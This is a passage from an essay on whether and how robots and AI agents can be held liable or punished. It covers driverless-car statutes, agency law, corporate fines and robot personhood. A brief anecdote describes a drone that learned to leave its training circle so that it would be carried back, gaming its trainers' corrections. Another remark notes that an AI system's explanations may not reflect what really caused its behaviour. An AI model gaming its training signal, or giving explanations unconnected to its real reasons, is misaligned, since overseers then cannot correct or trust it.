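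Driverless cars are a harder case because traffic law assumes a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

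Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Before a car may legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to regulators for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government expects the 2024 Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

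Asaro anticipated this in 2006, writing that the designers of an automated driver take over the responsibility that a human driver usually bears. The statutes put that idea into law without a new theory of agency, which counts against his later view that lawmakers need one. Cars are a favourable case, though, because they do one job on public roads and a regulator can refuse to license them.

An AI agent that books travel, sends emails and spends money has no licence and no single job. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third connected it to a payment system, while the user gave the instructions. This makes Huberman's unanswered question about who the deployer is much more pressing. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyse such systems but doubts that its usual remedies will be enough. Principals control human agents through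 incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement, which may work poorly on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that humans should remain responsible for what an agent does, and that other companies can block its unwanted actions because it has to work through their software. If they are right, letting banks stop suspicious payments may prevent more harm than a rule about who pays for the harm afterwards.

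## Whether a robot can be punished

Anyone with enough money can compensate a victim, and an insurer often does, but punishment has to fall on the offender. If a robot does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human had a guilty mind, it seems a court must either punish the robot or punish nobody.

### What the aims of punishment require

Lawyers usually justify punishment by retribution, deterrence, reform or incapacitation. Suppose a robot forklift in a warehouse learns to save time by cutting corners, then crushes a worker.

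Retribution means making offenders suffer because they deserve it. To be punished in this sense, the forklift would have to be to blame for the death, feel the punishment, and connect it with what it had done. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, finds that today's robots cannot meet these conditions but allows that later ones might. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, wonder whether punishing a self-driving car that had killed someone would mean giving it a virus, which they think would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

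The philosopher Zac Cogley disagrees that an offender has to feel pain. In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he argues that fixed rules will never be enough for a robot that works among people, especially in war, so its designers will have to build a machine that learns from experience and acts on its own goals and values. Such a machine would make choices, and people could reasonably blame it for bad ones. This is a good argument about some future military robot, but it supports blame better than punishment. A court would still have to find some treatment that mattered to the robot, or the sentence would serve only onlookers.

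Deterrence can also work without pain, if the offender can foresee a penalty and will change its behaviour to avoid it. Jerry Kaplan argued in Fortune that people, companies and intelligent machines all have goals, and that punishments work by interfering with those goals. If the forklift's program treated a month in storage as thousands of lost deliveries, the threat of storage might slow it down at corners. But its designers would have to make it sensitive to that threat, and they could give it a speed limit instead. Legal threats are needed for people because nobody can program them to obey a limit. Designers may also be unable to make a learning machine obey a limit reliably, but then they can hardly count on it to respond to threats.

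Engineers can retrain the forklift, but that is closer to repair, like fitting new brake pads to a car, than to reform. A prisoner who reforms comes to see that he did wrong and decides to live differently. Harsh treatment can also teach a machine the wrong lesson. Weigend retells the case of a drone that its trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it strayed out, they switched it off and carried it back. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because somebody would then carry it back in.

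Incapacitation requires only that the offender is dangerous and that someone can stop it, so having a body is enough for a robot to be incapacitated. The police can lock a robotic forklift in a shed or have it crushed, and it will not hurt anyone again. But a building manager takes an unsafe lift out of service for the same reason, and this does not punish the lift. Confinement is a punishment only when it also condemns the offender for an offence.

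Medieval courts condemned animals. European Review of Books' *The art of losing* describes a sow that a tribunal at Falaise, in France, tried in 1386 for killing a child. The court had her maimed in the head and forelegs, as she had injured the child, and then hanged. The sow could feel what was happening to her, though she couldn't have understood why. A robot cannot feel even that. *Punishable AI*, by Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, explored corporal punishment with a many-legged robot whose legs people could break one after another. The damage was permanent, and the robot kept working as long as most of its legs were intact. Breaking a leg changes how such a robot walks, but the robot can learn from the break only if its program treats it as a signal about something the robot did, and even then the signal is a form of training.

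### One program in a thousand robots

Suppose the warehouse company runs a thousand forklifts on the same program, and only one has killed anyone. The court could crush that one, but the other 999 would have taken the corner the same way and differ only in that no worker was standing there. If the offender is the program, the punishment must apply to all thousand machines. Asaro raises this as a difficulty in deciding what counts as one robot, and notes that copyright law might suggest treating all the copies as a single legal subject.

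The first answer is more plausible if the forklifts keep learning after they are sold. If each has learned on its own warehouse floor, the one that killed has a history that the others lack, much as one twin can be guilty and the other innocent. Yet its owner could save what it had learned before the court crushed it, and load that into a new forklift. It would then be strange to say that the offender had been executed. And if one program on the company's server controls all thousand forklifts, none of them has its own controller to convict.

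A safety engineer would not find this very puzzling, because she would look for the fault and correct it in every copy that had it. The identity problem is therefore most serious for retribution, which requires the court to find the guilty party and spare the innocent. Christina Mulligan makes the related point in *Revenge Against Robots* that when many similar devices make the same mistake, people may well blame the developer, even if nobody can explain the mistake.

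### What Coffee found about punishing companies

Companies are also hard to locate in any one body, but courts have found ways to punish them, with some mistakes along the way. Coffee recounts that church courts excommunicated corporations until Pope Innocent IV forbade it in the thirteenth century on the ground that a corporation had no soul to lose.

Coffee writes mainly about fines. He starts from the economists' view that a fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction is greater than the profit from the crime. If a crime would bring in $1 million and the chance of conviction is 8%, the fine has to exceed $12.5 million. A company worth only $10 million cannot pay that, so no fine will deter it. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. Courts can imprison an individual when a fine is not enough, but they cannot imprison a company because it has no body.

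Coffee then considers the incentives of individual managers. A plant manager who expects to lose his job if he misses a profit target, and who thinks conviction much less likely, will be tempted to falsify a safety report even when the company can expect to lose more from the crime than it gains. Coffee draws here on Herbert Simon, who found that managers tend to accept the first solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. An overworked manager may therefore lie because it is the first adequate solution he finds.

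Large fines also hurt the wrong people. Shareholders and creditors lose money first, then workers lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices. Judges know this and often keep fines low. General Electric paid $437,500 for its part in a price-fixing conspiracy in the 1950s, less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year. Coffee therefore wants courts to pursue both the company and the responsible individuals, and to collect very severe fines in shares. The company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Its managers' stock options would lose value and the managers would worry about a takeover, but the company would keep the cash it needs to pay its staff.

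Asaro was interested in whether punishment can change how an organisation makes decisions. In passages that Bhargava and Velasquez quote from pages 170 and 182 of his chapter, he proposes to learn about punishing robots from how companies are punished. He also says it is "no coincidence" that Coffee relied so heavily on Simon. He doesn't explain the remark there, but Simon was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence and studied decisions in people, organisations and computers. Asaro cautions that robots differ from companies in many important ways, and that "a great deal of work" remains before anyone can judge how fruitful the analogy is.

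Coffee's results suggest that fines would not work well on robots. A robot has no money, so it cannot pay a fine large enough to deter it, a problem Coffee calls the deterrence trap. It also has no managers who worry about their careers. His advice to look for ways to influence an offender from the inside may be more useful. A court could order the forklift's maker to retrain it and let an outside engineer check the work, much as American courts have put convicted companies on probation. But the maker would receive the order and bear the cost.

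### Bhargava and Velasquez's objection

Bhargava and Velasquez try to do some of the work Asaro asked for. They focus on moral responsibility because they think it obvious that the law can hold almost anything responsible, from companies to beetles. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If the moral reasons for and against holding companies responsible make little sense when applied to robots, the responsibility of companies has little to teach about the responsibility of robots.
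2. The reasons worth taking seriously depend on the human beings in the company. Blaming the company may lead its shareholders to supervise the managers better, which counts in favour. It may also cost an innocent cleaner her job, which counts against.
3. A company is made up of human beings and can act only through them.
4. A robot is not made up of human beings, and once it is running it doesn't act through them.
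5. The reasons therefore do not carry over to robots, and the comparison has little to teach.

An imagined case is meant to support the fourth premise. A racist programmer writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs, but the software keeps turning down the same kinds of applicants. A racist organisation, by contrast, would change if all its members changed their minds.

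The two philosophers add a second argument for anyone who believes that a company has a mind of its own. If the employees who carried out a bad act are to blame for it, the company has the excuse that it could do only what they made it do. If none of them is to blame, someone would still have to show that the company's own intentions brought about the act in the right way. The philosophers imagine a mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms shoots the rival with a real gun, thinking it's a toy. The boss wanted the man dead, but he didn't murder him. Robots don't face this difficulty because they act without members, so the philosophers recommend arguing about robots' responsibility directly.

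The fourth premise is overstated. Bhargava and Velasquez claim that no human agents are involved in what an autonomous machine does, but the bank can withdraw its mortgage software at any time, and a warehouse manager who reads reports of forklifts cutting corners can stop the fleet. People go on making choices about a robot after it has been programmed, and punishing them could change those choices. This strengthens the case for punishing the bank or the warehouse company, but not the case for punishing the machine. The objection also applies to Asaro's narrower interest in deterrence, because all of Coffee's pressure points work through human fears and ambitions.

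### The wish to see someone punished

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". He argued that people look for a culpable wrongdoer when someone is badly hurt, but that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody is culpable. Punishing the robot is not appropriate, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve punishment. Danaher feared that the public would then turn on a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that punished nobody.

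There is some evidence that people want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, ran two studies with a total of 3,559 participants, comparing legal personhood for machines with existing ways of assigning liability. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved. The studies were done before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since. They also measured what people say about imagined cases, which may differ from what would satisfy someone whose brother was killed by a forklift.

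Mulligan thinks the law should take such feelings seriously. She imagines a society in which a generous charity immediately pays every accident victim. The victims would have all the money they needed, but many would still resent a driver who simply walked away. She thinks they want satisfaction, by which she means having their standing restored after someone has wronged them. She argues that if a victim is angry at the robot, action against the robot may provide that satisfaction.

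The psychology she cites only partly supports her argument. One study found that revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer understood that he was suffering for what he had done, and today's robots cannot understand that. Another found that punishing someone can keep the victim thinking about the offence. She is more convincing about courts. Victims may gain satisfaction from telling their story and hearing a judge say that they were wronged, and a public inquiry into the forklift could give the worker's family much of this without sentencing a machine.

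Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, argues for holding robots criminally liable on grounds that don't depend on whether they can suffer. The argument covers only robots that can make moral decisions, act on their reasons for them and communicate those reasons. If such a robot falls below the minimum moral standards society expects of it, a court can call it a criminal. This condemns the wrong and may ease the victim's emotional harm, even where no human was sufficiently at fault to convict. Hu would still prosecute any guilty manufacturer, trainer or owner, and thinks a case against the robot might help identify them.

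The condition about reasons is hard to meet, because a modern AI system can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything it does, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. Courts would need a way to tell whether an explanation reflects the real cause before they relied on it. An investigation could also identify the guilty humans without putting the robot on trial. The remaining reason to punish the robot is the value of condemnation where no human is guilty, and Bhargava and Velasquez cast doubt on that value in discussing companies. They argue that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. On that view, the forklift death might just be a terrible accident.

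Harm caused by a robot might also be a crime committed by a person. Gless, Silverman and Weigend point out that anyone who releases a self-teaching robot among people can foresee that it might get out of control. They would convict the operator only for failing to take reasonable measures to control the risk. Even with that limit, some cases that look like retribution gaps would turn out to involve a negligent person.

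Weigend describes a different defence of robot guilt by Simmler and Nora Markwalder, who hold that guilt does not depend on whether an offender has free will. In their view, the law attributes freedom to people because they expect one another to follow rules, and it punishes those who disappoint that expectation. If people came to expect the same of robots, robots could be guilty too. Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove this forecast. But he finds it hard to imagine people having such expectations of robots, and thinks that if they did, "criminal sanctions" would be an old-fashioned name for the response, since the term implies moral blame.

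### Punishing the company

Weigend would rather punish the company that uses the robot. He considers two theories of corporate crime. Under the first, an employee's guilt transfers to the employer, which works badly here because the forklift has no guilt to transfer. Under the second, a company is to blame for organising itself badly, and he thinks this theory could apply. A company has a defect in its organisation if it sends out a machine without being able to predict that it will act safely, or lets it go on learning without monitoring it. If the law ignored that defect, firms might replace employees with robots to escape prosecution.

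Asaro limits when a company can be held criminally liable, partly because he expects strict criminal liability to discourage useful robots. The company must control the robot and benefit from its work, and prosecutors must show at least negligence in programming, testing or supervising it. For the forklift, that could mean proving that managers had reports of near misses at the corner and did nothing.

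This seems the most workable proposal, since a company can pay a fine and change how it supervises its machines. It still has the weaknesses that Coffee found in corporate fines, which fall partly on people who did nothing wrong. It is also harder to apply when one firm designed the robot, another wrote its software and a third owns it. Some countries don't recognise corporate crime. Germany, for example, imposes only administrative fines on companies, and a bill that would have gone further failed in 2021. Where a company took every reasonable precaution, no one is punishable under Weigend's rule, and Danaher's gap remains. That may be the right result, because wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment.

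### Making the robot a legal person

A legislature could try to avoid these difficulties by declaring the robot a legal person. Asaro wrote in 2016 that treating robots as fictitious persons, like companies, "does not really solve the problem". It would still be unclear which copies of a program made up the person, how to punish it, how to correct its behaviour and how to compensate the people it had hurt. A forklift declared a legal person would still own nothing, so any money for the worker's family would have to come from the owner or the maker, whom the law can already order to pay.

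Making a robot a legal person could leave victims worse off if it limited their claims to the money in a fund like Pagallo's digital peculium. Compulsory insurance would protect them better and wouldn't require the robot to be a legal person.

Asaro thinks machines might one day become legal and moral agents, and that some or all of the present law might then apply to them. He thinks dealing with such machines is probably an easier problem than designing a fair liability system in the meantime.

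In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The proposal concerned civil liability and had little to do with punishment. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. As Weigend notes, the Commission left the idea out of its 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulated how companies market certain systems and kept responsibility with manufacturers and users. The act that became law in 2024 does not create electronic persons either.

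Simon Chesterman's 2020 article helps to explain why the idea of robot personhood keeps coming back. He separated two kinds of argument for it. The practical kind is that personhood would be a convenient way to assign liability or ownership, as it is for companies. The other is that machines may become so like human beings that they are entitled to it. People often make the first argument with examples that appeal to the second. The forklift is nothing like a human being, so only the practical argument applies to it, and that argument fails if personhood does not produce anyone better able to pay.

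Some American legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI systems altogether. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio's House of Representatives in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from legal personhood, and make the people and companies that own, use or develop them responsible for the harm they do.
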